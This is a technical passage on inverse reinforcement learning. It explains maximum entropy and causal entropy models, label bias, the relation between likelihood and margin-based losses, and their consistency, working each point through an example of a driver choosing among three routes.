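Ziebart and colleagues assigned probabilities to whole paths. Let $\phi(\tau)$ be the feature totals along a trajectory, so that its reward is $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$. When each action has a known outcome, their model is

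$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta^\top \phi(\tau')}.$$

The partition function $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, no matter where the two trajectories separate.

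The formula comes from an attempt to fix an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which many different distributions over paths can satisfy. Suppose a fourth route opened with the same time and number of turns as route 1. Any division of traffic between the two would give the same feature averages, even one that put all of it on the new route, though nothing in the features supports that preference.

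Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among the distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy,

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau),$$

which is the distribution least committed to anything the constraints do not require. In the example, it divides the traffic equally between the two identical routes. It also yields a single random policy, while Abbeel and Ng needed a mixture of several policies.

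### Label bias

The action model and the path model can assign different probabilities to the same path even when all the rewards are equal. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 leaves A on its own road, while paths 1 and 2 leave on a shared road and separate later.

In the action model, the driver at A chooses between two roads. The best continuation is equally good on both, so the driver takes each with probability one half. One road later forks into paths 1 and 2, which are equally likely, so each has a probability of one quarter. In the path model, the driver chooses among all three paths at once, and each has a probability of one third. The action model's probabilities also differ for the return trip from B to A, although the roads and rewards are the same.

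This effect is called label bias, a term from earlier work on models that label sequences such as sentences. Paths compete for probability only where they separate, so a path with fewer forks gets a larger share, and a worse path can even become the most probable. The table shows an example at a temperature of 1, where paths 1 and 2 each have a reward 0.2 higher than path 3.

| Path | Equal rewards: action model | Equal rewards: path model | Paths 1 and 2 better by 0.2: action model | Paths 1 and 2 better by 0.2: path model |
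|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% | 27.5% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 33.3% | 45.0% | 29.0% |

A learner that fits the action model to a driver who follows the path model will infer the wrong preferences. If the driver uses all three paths equally, the shared road carries two thirds of the trips. The action model can match that share only if paths 1 and 2 have a higher reward than path 3.

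### Why maximum entropy gives maximum likelihood

Maximising entropy and maximising likelihood sound like different aims, but with a linear reward they lead to the same weights. The entropy problem is to choose the probabilities $P(\tau)$ that maximise $H(P)$ while matching the demonstrated feature averages, $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau) = \hat\mu$. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each feature constraint, which gives the Lagrangian

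$$\Lambda(P,\theta) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau) - \hat\mu\Big).$$

For fixed $\theta$, setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives $\log P(\tau) = \theta^\top\phi(\tau) + \text{constant}$. The constant has to be $-\log Z(\theta)$, so the solution is the path model, and the multipliers play the part of reward weights. Substituting this solution into the Lagrangian cancels the terms in $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\phi(\tau)$ and leaves the dual function

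$$g(\theta) = \log Z(\theta) - \theta^\top\hat\mu .$$

Its minimum over $\theta$ equals the highest entropy that the constraints allow. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the path model is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log P(\tau_i \mid \theta) = \theta^\top\hat\mu - \log Z(\theta) = -g(\theta),$$

so minimising the dual function maximises the likelihood. The step depends on linearity, because only then does the average reward of the demonstrations depend on nothing but $\hat\mu$. A learner can still maximise the likelihood of a non-linear reward, such as a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that this works well in practice, although it loses the feature-matching justification.

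The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the demonstrated features minus the expected features:

$$\hat\mu - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi(\tau)].$$

Gradient ascent raises a feature's weight when the expert's paths contain more of that feature on average than the model's paths do, and lowers it when they contain less. At the maximum the two averages agree, so the modelled behaviour has the same expected return as the demonstrations. Computing the model's average requires summing over all paths, which dynamic programming can do without listing them.

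The demonstrated averages are estimates. Ziebart and colleagues note that, for bounded features, the error bounds on these estimates grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. A learner can allow for the error by requiring the averages to match only approximately. Dudík and Schapire showed that this is equivalent to penalizing the absolute values of the weights.

### The likelihood solution for the driver

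The driver makes a single decision, at A, so the action model and the path model give the same probabilities. The weights in this example are costs, so the gradient changes sign and becomes the expected features minus the demonstrated ones.

When the weights are zero, each route has probability one third. The expected features are then 3 for time and 1 for turns, while the driver's averages are 2.8 and 0.5. The gradient is therefore $(0.2, 0.5)$, so a step along it increases the penalty on both time and turns. The table shows the results after one step of size 1 and at the maximum.

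| | Weights | Probabilities of routes 1, 2 and 3 | Expected time and turns | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3, 1 | −1.099 |
| After one step | (0.2, 0.5) | 49%, 36%, 15% | 2.78, 0.66 | −0.924 |
| Maximum | (0.135, 0.828) | 60%, 30%, 10% | 2.8, 0.5 | −0.898 |

In this small case, algebra gives the maximum directly. Route 1 is twice as popular as route 2, so its reward must be higher by $\log 2$, which means $w_2 - w_1 = 0.693$. Route 2 is three times as popular as route 3, so $2w_1 + w_2 = \log 3 = 1.099$. Solving these two equations gives $w = (0.135, 0.828)$. The entropy of the fitted distribution is 0.898, which equals the negative average log-likelihood, as the duality implies.

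These weights describe a driver who mildly dislikes time on the road and strongly dislikes turning, with one turn about as unwelcome as six units of time. The margin solution described a driver who liked being on the road. The two methods also respond differently to the rare trips. If the driver had taken route 2 once and route 3 three times, the margin weights would have stayed at $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, because the driver would still have taken route 1 on more than half the trips. The likelihood weights would have moved to $(-0.963, 0.828)$, which correctly reflects a driver who often chose the longest route.

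The fit is exact because two weights are enough to set the relative probabilities of three routes. With many routes and few features, the model would still reproduce the feature averages but generally not the share of every route. The temperature here is 1. At a temperature of 2, weights twice as large would give the same probabilities, so the trips determine only the ratio of the weights to the temperature. Ratia and colleagues fix the scale of the weights by making them non-negative and having them sum to 1, which leaves the modeller to set the temperature separately.

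The path model has its own weakness, because its results depend on what the modeller counts as a separate path. Suppose route 1 divides partway along into two parallel streets with the same total time and no turns, and the driver used each street on three of the six trips. Nothing the driver cares about has changed. But the path model now has four routes, with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent, and its best weights move to $(0.366, 0.366)$. One turn now counts as much as one unit of time, rather than six units. The action model keeps the original weights, since it gives the two streets equal probability once the driver reaches them. Economists call this the red bus, blue bus problem, after a commuter whose predicted use of buses rises when the company paints half of them another colour. Equal thirds is therefore the better prediction when the three paths are distinct, but not when they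 are near-duplicates.

### Random outcomes and the soft-optimal policy

In many problems an action can have several outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues extended the path model to these cases by multiplying in the transition probabilities:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

They presented this as an approximation that holds when randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later derived the formula without that assumption. Their derivation starts from the weights that the transition probabilities alone give to trajectories. Among the distributions that match the demonstrated features, the formula gives the one closest to those weights in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

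The derivation gives the formula a precise meaning, but the formula still treats luck as something the expert can choose. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long but certain path, or take a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the path model gives the safe path a weight of $e$, the lucky shortcut $e/2$ and the unlucky shortcut almost nothing. It therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost always reaches the goal when it does. No policy could produce this, because the shortcut leads to the bad state half the time.

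The cause lies in which entropy the model maximises. Without discounting, and apart from the randomness of the starting state, the entropy of a trajectory has two parts:

$$\sum_t H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) \;+\; \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_t).$$

The randomness of the environment contributes the left-hand sum, and maximising the total favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, maximise only the right-hand sum, called the causal entropy. It measures how random each action is given what the agent knows at the time. With the same feature-matching constraint, the solution is a policy that satisfies

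$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

Over a fixed number of steps, the learner computes these values backwards from the last step. It uses value iteration but replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which acts as a soft maximum. For values of 5 and 1 it gives 5.02, close to the ordinary maximum. For two values of 5 it gives 5.69, because having two good options is worth more than having one. The resulting soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus. In the shortcut example, the safe path is worth 1 and the shortcut −49.5 on average, so the policy almost never takes the shortcut.

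The soft maximum also removes label bias. If every reward is zero in the example with three equal paths, the later fork has a soft value of $\log 2$, because two paths continue from it. At A, the shared road has a weight of 2 and path 3 has a weight of 1, so the shared road gets two thirds of the trips and each path gets one third. Gleave and Toyer prove that the soft-optimal policy reproduces the path model whenever the transitions and the starting state are deterministic. Unlike the values in the Boltzmann action model, soft values account for the randomness in the expert's own later choices.

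The duality carries over, and the gradient is again the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. With random transitions, Gleave and Toyer's proof that the likelihood and the dual function agree requires the frequencies of recorded outcomes to match the transition probabilities. A small record will satisfy this only approximately.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove a guarantee about prediction. Suppose a forecaster predicts each of the expert's actions from what has happened so far, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action taken. If an adversary can choose any expert behaviour with the right feature expectations, the maximum causal entropy policy gives the forecaster the smallest possible worst-case loss. This supports using the model for cautious prediction when little else is known about the expert, but it does not show that real experts choose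 actions as the model describes.

### The same model in economics

Economists had derived almost the same model more than twenty years earlier, from a different account of why choices vary. In the dynamic discrete choice model that Rust published in 1987, each action $a$ carries an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$ that the decision-maker can see but the analyst cannot. For example, route 3 might carry an extra reward on a day when the driver needs milk, because it passes a shop. The driver picks the action with the highest total, $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, so the choice looks random only to the analyst, who can't see $\varepsilon(a)$.

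Rust assumed that these shocks are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long upper tail, centred on zero and with a scale $\sigma$. The probability of each action is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}},$$

and the expected value of the best total is $\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$. With $\sigma = 1$, these are the equations of the soft-optimal policy. The scale of the shocks plays the part of the temperature.

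The entropy bonus corresponds to the average shock of the chosen action. When a person chooses action $a$, its shock averages $-\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which is larger for less likely actions because people take unattractive actions only when something unusual favours them. In the model fitted to the driver, the shock averages 0.51 on trips by route 1, 1.20 on trips by route 2 and 2.30 on trips by route 3. Adding these to the routes' rewards of −0.41, −1.10 and −2.20 gives about 0.11 in each case, so on this reading the trip on route 3 was as good a decision as the others.

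The two accounts fit the same data equally well, but the result means something different under each. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* questions why people would care about the entropy of their own policies, and regards unobserved rewards as the more natural explanation. That explanation also makes restrictive assumptions. Economists chose the extreme value distribution for the shocks largely because it gives simple formulas. The shocks have to be independent over time, which they aren't if a driver visits a relative on route 3 every day for a week.

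Economists mainly use the fitted rewards to predict behaviour under untried policies. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish households' preferences about owning and trading cars from choices made while the tax on new cars was high, then computed what would happen at other rates. They found that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most people better off, increase revenue and reduce emissions.

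### Hidden goals and several experts

A probability model can include facts about the expert that the record leaves out. Suppose a driver has gone from A to B along some path, and the destination $G$ is unknown. If the reward weights are the same for every destination, Bayes' rule and the path model give

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \;\propto\; P(G)\,\frac{Z_{B \to G}}{Z_{A \to G}},$$

where $Z_{B\to G}$ is the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from B to $G$. The reward of the path so far is the same for every destination and cancels out. A destination becomes more probable when the remaining journey to it is easier from B than the whole journey was from A. Ziebart and colleagues use this kind of inference to predict where drivers are going from the first part of a trip.

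Several experts can share a record in a similar way. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, consider unlabelled demonstrations from people with different aims. Their method uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Given a current guess at each group's reward, the learner computes the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group:

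$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j\,P(\tau_i \mid \theta_j)}{\sum_k \rho_k\,P(\tau_i \mid \theta_k)},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the estimated share of demonstrations from group $j$. It then fits each group's reward again, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging there, and updates the shares. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues demonstrated the approach by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator.

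Expectation maximisation may settle on a poor grouping, so the result can depend on the starting guess. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) therefore begins by clustering the demonstrations by their features. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the data influence how many reward functions there are. A mixture needs enough evidence about each expert to tell the groups apart. The driver's ten trips could have come from one person or from several, but a single set of weights already reproduces the shares exactly, so the likelihood gives no reason to prefer more than one.

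## How the two losses are related, and where they part

The margin and likelihood solutions for the driver differ even in the sign of the weight on time. Both used the same trips and reward family, so the difference comes from the losses. When every action has a known outcome, two changes turn the likelihood loss into the hinge loss.

### From the likelihood to the hinge loss

Write $s_\theta(\tau) = \theta^\top\phi(\tau)$ for the score of a trajectory and $\tau_E$ for a demonstration. At temperature $\beta$, the path model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to $e^{s_\theta(\tau)/\beta}$. The negative log-likelihood of the demonstration, multiplied by $\beta$, is

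$$L_\beta(\theta) = \beta\log\sum_\tau e^{s_\theta(\tau)/\beta} \;-\; s_\theta(\tau_E).$$

Multiplying the loss by $\beta$ does not change where its minimum lies. The first term is then the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward plus $\beta$ times entropy. The scaled loss is therefore the gap between this maximum and the demonstration's return, which is the quantity that min-max IRL minimises. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two objectives agree when transitions are deterministic, though not in general on a finite dataset when transitions are random.

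To see what happens as the temperature falls, take the highest score $s^*$ out of the sum:

$$\beta\log\sum_\tau e^{s_\theta(\tau)/\beta} = s^* + \beta\log\sum_\tau e^{(s_\theta(\tau)-s^*)/\beta}.$$

No term in the right-hand sum exceeds 1, and the best trajectory's term equals 1. With $M$ trajectories, the whole expression is therefore at least $s^*$ and at most $s^* + \beta\log M$. For the driver's three routes at a temperature of 0.1, the excess is at most 0.11. With four actions and 100 steps there are $4^{100}$ trajectories, and the bound rises to 13.9, so a long problem may need a much lower temperature before the limit is a good approximation. At zero temperature only the maximum remains:

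$$L_0(\theta) = \max_\tau s_\theta(\tau) - s_\theta(\tau_E).$$

This is the older suboptimality loss from inverse optimization. In structured prediction, the field that trains models to output whole objects such as sentence parses, it is known as the structured perceptron loss. Adding the task loss $l(\tau)$, the margin by which the demonstration should beat $\tau$, inside the maximum gives the structured hinge loss:

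$$\max_\tau\big[s_\theta(\tau) + l(\tau)\big] - s_\theta(\tau_E).$$

Lowering the temperature to zero discards information about every alternative except the best one. It also removes the penalty for ties. Under the likelihood, a two-way tie for best adds at least $\beta\log 2$ to the loss, and this minimum shrinks to zero with the temperature. Zero weights, which make all routes tie, then fit any record perfectly. In the economists' version of the model, the hidden shocks shrink to zero. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an MDP without shocks generally has a single best action in each state, so a driver whose choices in the same state vary must be making mistakes.

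The task loss again rules out zero weights by requiring the demonstrated route to outscore the others by a definite margin. But the modeller chooses the size of that margin, and the scores no longer translate into a probability for each route.

The Boltzmann action model has the same zero-temperature limit. For one decision, $-\beta\log P(a \mid s)$ tends to $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the value lost by taking $a$ instead of a best action. Without discounting, these losses sum to $L_0$ along a trajectory. Label bias, which separates the action model from the path model, therefore has no effect on the loss at zero temperature.

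### Losses in between

Keeping both the temperature and the task loss gives the softmax-margin loss:

$$\beta\log\sum_\tau e^{(s_\theta(\tau)+l(\tau))/\beta} - s_\theta(\tau_E).$$

The table shows the best weights for the driver's record of six, three and one trips, with a task loss of 1 for any route other than the one taken. The bottom row gives the perceptron and hinge solutions.

| Temperature | Likelihood | Softmax-margin |
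|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.14, 0.83) | (0.03, 1.15) |
| 0.5 | (0.07, 0.41) | (−0.11, 0.80) |
| 0.1 | (0.01, 0.08) | (−0.28, 0.68) |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−0.33, 0.67) |

As the temperature falls, the likelihood weights shrink in proportion to it but keep their direction at every temperature above zero. The softmax-margin weights change direction, and the weight on time becomes negative between temperatures of 1 and 0.5. The driver therefore appears to like being on the road because of the size of the required margin relative to the temperature. Google's algorithm for learning route preferences from Google Maps trips also covers both losses.

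Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, give a recipe that produces all of these losses. The modeller picks a function $\Omega$ that penalises some distributions over trajectories more than others. If $p_E$ puts all its probability on the demonstration, the loss is

$$\max_p\Big[\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,s_\theta(\tau) - \Omega(p)\Big] + \Omega(p_E) - s_\theta(\tau_E).$$

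Setting $\Omega = 0$ gives the perceptron loss. Setting $\Omega$ to minus $\beta$ times the entropy gives the scaled negative log-likelihood, and setting it to minus the expected task loss gives the hinge loss. Adding those two penalties gives softmax-margin. Every loss in this family is convex in the scores and never negative.

The recipe also yields losses that combine features of the likelihood and hinge losses. If $\Omega(p) = \tfrac12\sum_\tau p(\tau)^2$, the predicted probabilities are $\max(s_\theta(\tau) - t, 0)$, with the threshold $t$ chosen to make them sum to 1. This rule, called sparsemax, can give poor routes a probability of exactly zero. For the driver, it gives weights of about $(-0.03, 0.27)$, which reproduce the shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent as exactly as the likelihood does. But if the driver always took route 1, the loss would reach zero once route 1's score was 1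 higher than any other route's, as with the hinge loss.

Blondel and colleagues also show that the positions can merge only so far, because a loss with a margin can never come from a proper scoring rule combined with an invertible map between scores and probabilities. With sparsemax, for example, once route 1 leads by 1, any larger lead gives the same prediction of 100 per cent, so one cannot recover the scores from the probabilities.

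### One framework for five algorithms

Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the methods through their update rules. They treat the building of a sentence's parse tree as an MDP in which each action applies a grammar rule, and use five IRL algorithms to learn the rules' scores. Each algorithm minimises a "dissimilarity" between the demonstrations and the behaviour that a reward produces, and most of them differ only in what they subtract from the demonstrated features:

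| Algorithm | Subtracted from the demonstrated features |
|---|---|
| Perceptron | Features of the best plan |
| Maximum margin planning | Features of the best plan after adding the task loss |
| Maximum entropy | Average features over all plans, weighted by probability |

The perceptron is maximum margin planning without the task loss or the penalty on the weights. Making its updates multiplicative instead of additive gives MWAL, provided the signs of the weights are known. Restoring the penalty at full strength, with a special sequence of step sizes, gives Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The fifth algorithm, policy matching, penalises the squared differences between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in each state. Ratia and colleagues group maximum likelihood under the Boltzmann action model with policy matching, since it matches the same probabilities with a logarithmic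 penalty.

Neu and Szepesvári note that the maximum entropy update approaches the perceptron's when one path has most of the probability. Multiplying the driver's likelihood weights by ten gives route 1 a probability of 99.9 per cent. The average features are then almost exactly those of route 1, which is also the best plan.

They call it "somewhat disputable" whether maximum entropy counts as IRL, because its dissimilarity doesn't use optimal policies. Later results on soft-optimal policies weaken this objection by showing that the method does rely on a form of optimality.

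### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian learner who wants a single reward can take the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the reward with the highest posterior probability. It maximises

$$\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid r) + \log P(r),$$

a measure of fit plus a preference among rewards. Most IRL objectives have this shape. A Gaussian prior centred on zero contributes a penalty on the squared length of the weights, as in maximum margin planning. A Laplacian prior contributes a penalty on absolute values, like the $\kappa$ term in Ng and Russell's linear programme.

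Ramachandran and Amir rely on this likeness when they equate that programme with a MAP estimate, a theorem they state without giving a proof. The penalties match, but the measures of fit are less alike. The programme's objective rises in proportion to the gap between the expert's action and the next best, whereas the Boltzmann log-likelihood levels off once the gap is large. Optimising the two as written would usually give rewards of different sizes.

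Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), widen the idea by letting the likelihood be any expression of the form

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid r) \propto e^{\alpha f(\mathcal{D},\, r)},$$

where $f$ is whatever measure of fit an algorithm uses. Maximum entropy, MWAL and policy matching then become MAP estimates with a uniform prior. So does Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, for which $f$ is the expert's estimated value minus the optimal value. Maximum margin planning corresponds to the same measure, or its square, with a Gaussian prior, but only "without the loss function".

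That omission matters because, for the driver, the fit $-L_0$ is never above zero and equals zero when all the weights are zero, which is also where the Gaussian prior peaks. The most probable reward would therefore be zero everywhere. The task loss prevents this, but the prior has no corresponding term.

There is a second difficulty with reading a margin method as a probability model. A true likelihood has to sum to 1 over all the records the expert might have produced. For a single demonstration, the expression $e^{-L_0/\beta}$ does not, and its sum depends on the reward. Dividing by that sum gives

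$$\frac{e^{(s_\theta(\tau_E)-s^*)/\beta}}{\sum_\tau e^{(s_\theta(\tau)-s^*)/\beta}} = \frac{e^{s_\theta(\tau_E)/\beta}}{\sum_\tau e^{s_\theta(\tau)/\beta}},$$

which is the path model again. The Bayesian reading describes the objective of a margin method accurately, but it does not supply a theory of how the demonstrations arose.

Bayesians also disagree about which summary of the posterior to use. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. Choi and Kim give a counterexample with five states in a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them, and the expert always takes the first action. Even with a prior centred on the true reward, the posterior mean makes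 the second action optimal at the left end, which contradicts the demonstrations. The MAP reward reproduces the expert's policy. The mean fails here because it includes rewards that conflict with the demonstrations, and these shift it outside the region where the expert's policy is optimal.

### An expert who never varies

Suppose the driver had taken route 1 on all ten trips. The average log-likelihood is

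$$-\log\big(1 + e^{-(w_2-w_1)} + e^{-(w_1+2w_2)}\big),$$

where the exponents contain route 1's leads over routes 2 and 3. Weights of $(1,2)$ give route 1 a probability of 73 per cent, $(2,4)$ gives 88 per cent and $(10,20)$ gives 99.995 per cent. Any weights that put route 1 strictly ahead fit better still when multiplied by a larger number, so the likelihood has no finite maximum. Feature matching fails for the same reason. The demonstrated averages are 3 for time and 0 for turns, which only route 1 can produce, but at finite weights the model always gives the other routes some probability.

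The learner therefore needs another criterion for choosing among rewards, and the result depends on that criterion. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the best weights are $(-0.49, 1.76)$ and route 1 has a probability of 87 per cent. Ratia and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which gives $(0,1)$ at any temperature and describes a driver indifferent to time. Classical inverse optimization, as Chan and colleagues describe it, typically picks the weights closest to a prior guess among those that make every decision optimal.

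The margin method chooses the shortest weight vector that gives route 1 a lead of at least 1 over each alternative. The solution is $(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, the same as for the record of six, three and one trips, although the average hinge loss is now 0 instead of 0.8. The likelihood method distinguishes the two drivers, giving finite weights for the earlier record and weights that grow without limit for this one.

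If a learner simply runs gradient ascent on the likelihood for the consistent driver, the weights grow for ever, but their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed this effect in classification. Data are separable when some weights classify every example correctly. On such data, they prove, gradient descent on the logistic loss produces weights of the form

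$$w(t) = \hat w\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $t$ counts the steps, $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with a margin of at least 1 on every example, and $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction therefore tends to that of $\hat w$, although nobody put a margin into the objective. They also cite a result by Rosset and colleagues that a squared penalty leads to the same direction as its strength goes to zero.

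For the driver, $\hat w$ is the margin solution. Starting from zero with steps of size 1, the weights reach about $(-2.1, 5.6)$ after a thousand steps, which gives route 1 a probability of 99.9 per cent. The ratio of the weights is −0.38, compared with −0.5 for the margin solution, and after a million steps it is still −0.43. The loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction shrinks only as $1/\log t$, so a learner that stops after a practical number of steps will not have the margin reward.

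The result carries over to IRL under these conditions:

- **A strict winner.** Some weights must put each demonstration strictly above every alternative. A second road with the same time and turns as route 1 would break this condition, because it ties with route 1 under any weights.
- **An exponential tail.** Once all the leads are large, the path model's loss is close to the sum of $e^{-\text{lead}}$ over the alternatives, so each comparison acts like one training example. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the margin direction.
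- **A linear reward and deterministic transitions.** These make each lead linear in the weights, as the theorem assumes. In the Boltzmann action model, $Q^*$ bends wherever the best continuation changes, so the theorem does not apply directly.
- **Plain gradient steps of a small, fixed size.** Soudry and colleagues stress that adaptive methods such as Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, change the limiting direction.

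The limit also requires the same margin over every alternative. Maximum margin planning can require larger margins over worse alternatives, but gradient ascent on the likelihood does not reproduce this. The softmax-margin loss does not either when the record is perfectly consistent, because its weights also grow without bound and the fixed task losses eventually become negligible beside the scores.

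### Where the positions part

Real experts rarely make the same choice every time, as the driver with ten identical trips does. Which loss suits a record of trips depends on whether the trips on routes 2 and 3 are evidence of preference or mistakes to ignore. This also affects whether the learned weights approach the true ones as more trips are recorded.

The losses also differ computationally. *SparseMAP* (2018) notes that in structured prediction, a subgradient of the perceptron or hinge loss requires only the best output, while the likelihood gradient requires probabilities over all outputs. The likelihood is smooth, unlike the hinge loss, but it can become non-convex when transitions are random, so gradient methods may not find the best reward.

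The fitted rewards can lead to different predictions even when both methods rank route 1 first. Suppose a new road opens with a time of 5 and no turns. Under the margin weights, its reward is 1.67, compared with 1 for route 1, so the driver should switch to it on every trip. Under the likelihood weights, its reward is slightly lower than route 1's, and the model predicts that the driver will take it on 31 per cent of trips and route 1 on 41 per cent.

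## When the expert is inconsistent or makes mistakes

The best-known objection to margin-based methods comes from Ziebart and colleagues, who argued in 2008 that maximum margin planning has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and much better than every alternative. They expected this to happen quite often, because experts behave imperfectly and planners leave out things that experts respond to. For example, a driver who avoids a street because of roadworks looks inconsistent to a learner whose map doesn't show the roadworks. Economists similarly attribute seemingly random choices to rewards that the analyst can't see.

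Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) write in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* that maximum margin planning is not robust to real-world noise and has lost favour to probabilistic policies.

### A driver with no majority route

The driver's original record suited the margin method because route 1 had six of the ten trips. Suppose instead that the driver took route 1 four times and routes 2 and 3 three times each. Route 1 is still the most common choice, but it no longer has a majority.

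Let route 1 lead both other routes by the same amount $t$, between 0 and 1. With a required margin of 1, each trip on route 1 has a hinge loss of $1-t$, and each trip on another route has a loss of $1+t$. If route 1's share of the trips is $p$, the average loss is

$$p(1-t) + (1-p)(1+t) = 1 + (1-2p)\,t.$$

For the original record, $p = 0.6$ and the loss falls from 1 to 0.8 as the lead grows to 1. For the new record, $p = 0.4$ and the loss rises as soon as route 1 has any lead. Every other change to the weights also raises the loss, so the hinge loss is smallest at zero weights, where the three routes tie and the method has learned nothing about the driver. Changing the size of the margin doesn't help because it only rescales the solution, and penalising the square of the slack also gives zero weights.

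Maximum likelihood gives a useful solution for the same record. Route 1 is chosen $4/3$ times as often as route 2, so $w_2 - w_1 = \log(4/3) = 0.288$. Routes 2 and 3 are chosen equally often, so $2w_1 + w_2 = 0$. Solving these equations gives $(w_1, w_2) = (-0.096, 0.192)$, which reproduces the shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent exactly.

Ten trips are weak evidence for those weights. The record is only 1.1 times as probable under them as under zero weights, so a cautious analyst might also call this driver indifferent. The difference between the methods matters more as the record grows. With a thousand trips in the same proportions, the record is more than 16,000 times as probable under the fitted weights as under zero weights, but the hinge loss is still smallest at zero.

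### When margin losses are consistent

A loss is statistically consistent for a task if minimising it with unlimited data gives the best possible predictions for that task. If the task is to predict the driver's next route, and all wrong answers are equally bad, the best prediction for the new record is route 1. Minimising the hinge loss leaves a tie, so the hinge loss is not consistent for this task.

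Liu (2007), in *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*, examined several extensions of support vector machines to more than two classes and found some inconsistent. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) reports that the hinge loss with equal margins is consistent only when some output has a probability of more than one half. That threshold is where $1-2p$ changes sign in the driver's loss. With two options, one always has at least half the probability, so the problem appears only with three or more.

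In *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) tested nine kinds of support vector machine on data with the same proportions as the driver's. They divided a circle into three unequal sectors, one for each class, and reassigned 90 per cent of the labels at random, so the correct class had a probability of 40 per cent at every point and the other two had 30 per cent each. They trained each kind of machine on 500 points at five strengths of regularisation. Three of the nine used only the largest margin violation for each example, as the structured hinge loss does, and all three predicted at random at every strength. Doğan and colleagues also prove that no rule for adjusting the regularisation to the amount of data can make these three consistent in general.

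Routes through a city are a harder case than most classification problems, since there may be thousands of reasonable paths between two points and no single one need carry half the trips. But the hinge loss in maximum margin planning can use unequal margins, which the result for equal margins does not cover. Nowak-Vila and colleagues analyse this more general case. Let $L(y, y')$ be the task loss between two outputs, and assume that it is symmetric. With more than two outputs, they prove, the hinge loss can be consistent only if $L$ is a distance and, for any three outputs $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, there is an output $z$ such that

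$$L(y_i, y_j) = L(y_i, z) + L(z, y_j) \quad \text{for each pair } i \ne j.$$

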